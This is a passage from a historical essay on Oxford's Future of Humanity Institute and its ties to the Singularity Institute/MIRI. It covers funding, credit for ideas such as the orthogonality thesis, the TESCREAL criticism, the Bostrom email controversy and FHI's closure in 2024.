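The institute needed the link with Oxford even less to win over its main donors. In the February 2011 interview, it estimated its income over the past year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between 36 and 50 per cent. Tallinn told GiveWell in May 2011 that the Singularity Institute was the first group to draw his attention to the problem of Friendly AI. According to the institute, he had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none and become a donor.

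Although Oxford had not persuaded Tallinn to give, he used it as evidence when he defended the institute to Karnofsky. He quoted Bostrom and cited the compliment that Google's Moshe Looks had given Yudkowsky at FHI's conference. He also hoped to meet Bostrom the following week and try out Karnofsky's arguments on him.

### Better arguments and lost credit

Some of the improvement in the arguments clearly took place in Oxford, above all in Bostrom's work on the orthogonality thesis. Muehlhauser also valued Bostrom's advice. In the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, he predicted that an hour with Bostrom and an hour with Paul Christiano would help his strategic thinking more than four hours of writing it up for public comment.

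It is less clear that the university itself improved anything. MIRI's staff in Berkeley commented heavily on drafts of *Superintelligence*, so part of the improvement came from them. FHI's main contribution was to pay Bostrom, a very able philosopher, who had no teaching duties and could spend five years on one book. A rich donor could in principle have arranged that elsewhere, though Bostrom might have found it harder to recruit colleagues.

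Citation counts show that Bostrom received more academic credit than Yudkowsky, but they don't explain why. The only Singularity Institute paper with a citation in Sotala's count was "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", by Joshua Fox and Shulman. Its title states much of the idea that Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. Bostrom's article became the usual reference for that idea, and his book *Superintelligence* has thousands of citations, far more than anything by Yudkowsky.

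The comparison isn't a fair test of prestige, because Bostrom gave a fuller defence in a philosophy journal, while Yudkowsky wrote mainly for the web. A commenter under *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* pointed out that people are taken seriously when they cite academic papers, which gives such papers an advantage over Yudkowsky's essays. An equally good journal article by an unaffiliated author would be a better comparison, but nobody in Berkeley had written one. An Oxford affiliation didn't guarantee publication either, since seven journals rejected Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory.

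The best argument that Oxford hid the origins of an idea concerns instrumental convergence. Bostrom's 2012 article on the subject did not cite Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom had cited in 2003. He may have forgotten its pages on the subject or preferred a more recent paper. Karnofsky also heard that many points in *Superintelligence* were new to AI researchers, although MIRI had been making similar arguments for years. Those researchers would naturally have associated the ideas with Bostrom.

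Other ideas were still credited to their originators. The textbook credits Yudkowsky with Friendly AI, and Karnofsky identified MIRI as the source of the term "Pascal's mugging". Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic, and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share" of building the new fields. There is good evidence that Berkeley lost credit, but little evidence that anyone at Oxford intended to take it.

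### The charge of borrowed prestige

Some critics object to the whole network that connected the two institutes. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the movement to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and traced the connection through transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. In their view, talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the movement avoid accountability. The journalist Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that popular visions of superintelligence and space settlement rest on weak science and suit the interests of technology billionaires.

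If critics are right, an Oxford institute made the beliefs of a small movement look like the findings of independent scholars. The criticism has some merit. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all written for the same transhumanist audience before FHI existed, so the two institutes' agreement was not that of unconnected scholars. Some of the funding was not independent either. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky helped to found, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, after *Superintelligence* had helped to change his mind. Those grants show that the book persuaded a rich funder, but they are not a separate academic judgement of it.

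Torres also found an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and said that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology in which he repudiated it. According to Ough, critics took both as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

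Defenders can reply that the history of an idea does not show whether it is true. Neither Shulman's inequality about when an AI would attack nor the model of a race between AI teams depends on transhumanism, and a critic can check both without trusting anyone at Oxford. FHI also won some outside support. The European Research Council, which awards grants by competitive peer review, gave it €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. When AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences, where specialists in the field reviewed their work.

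Nobody at FHI denied that the university offered some protection. One member told Sandberg that FHI had provided "legitimization", among other things, to the groups that came after it. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that people with unusual interests were "shielded from ridicule" in a place where scholars still wore gowns. Whether this was a fault depends on what the protection was for. An unpopular idea may need protection before anyone can examine it properly, but outsiders can easily mistake that protection for approval.

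### How much did Oxford endorse?

Oxford's approval was always limited. FHI existed because James Martin wanted to pay for research on the future, and Sandberg recalls that Martin spoke up for the institute on his visits. The Martin School, one part of the university, showed its confidence in FHI by renewing its support in 2011. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI administratively, was less enthusiastic. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", although this was only an impression.

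Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty wanted frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI grew larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy was then the largest in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

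FHI and the faculty quarrelled mostly about administration. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails about releasing one small grant that the university had already approved. The faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI's projects, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admitted that FHI had not invested enough in university politics.

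In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which Oxford did not welcome. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. In public, the university said only that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research, and it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

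FHI's closure is weak evidence against the arguments. Nobody at Oxford is known to have cited mistakes in FHI's research as the reason. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI, so the subject alone was not the problem. Toby Ord went on to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

But the closure does show how little an Oxford affiliation proved. The university employed FHI's researchers and let them use its name for 19 years without giving a collective judgement on the dangers of AI. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and succeeded as an independent organisation without Oxford's name.
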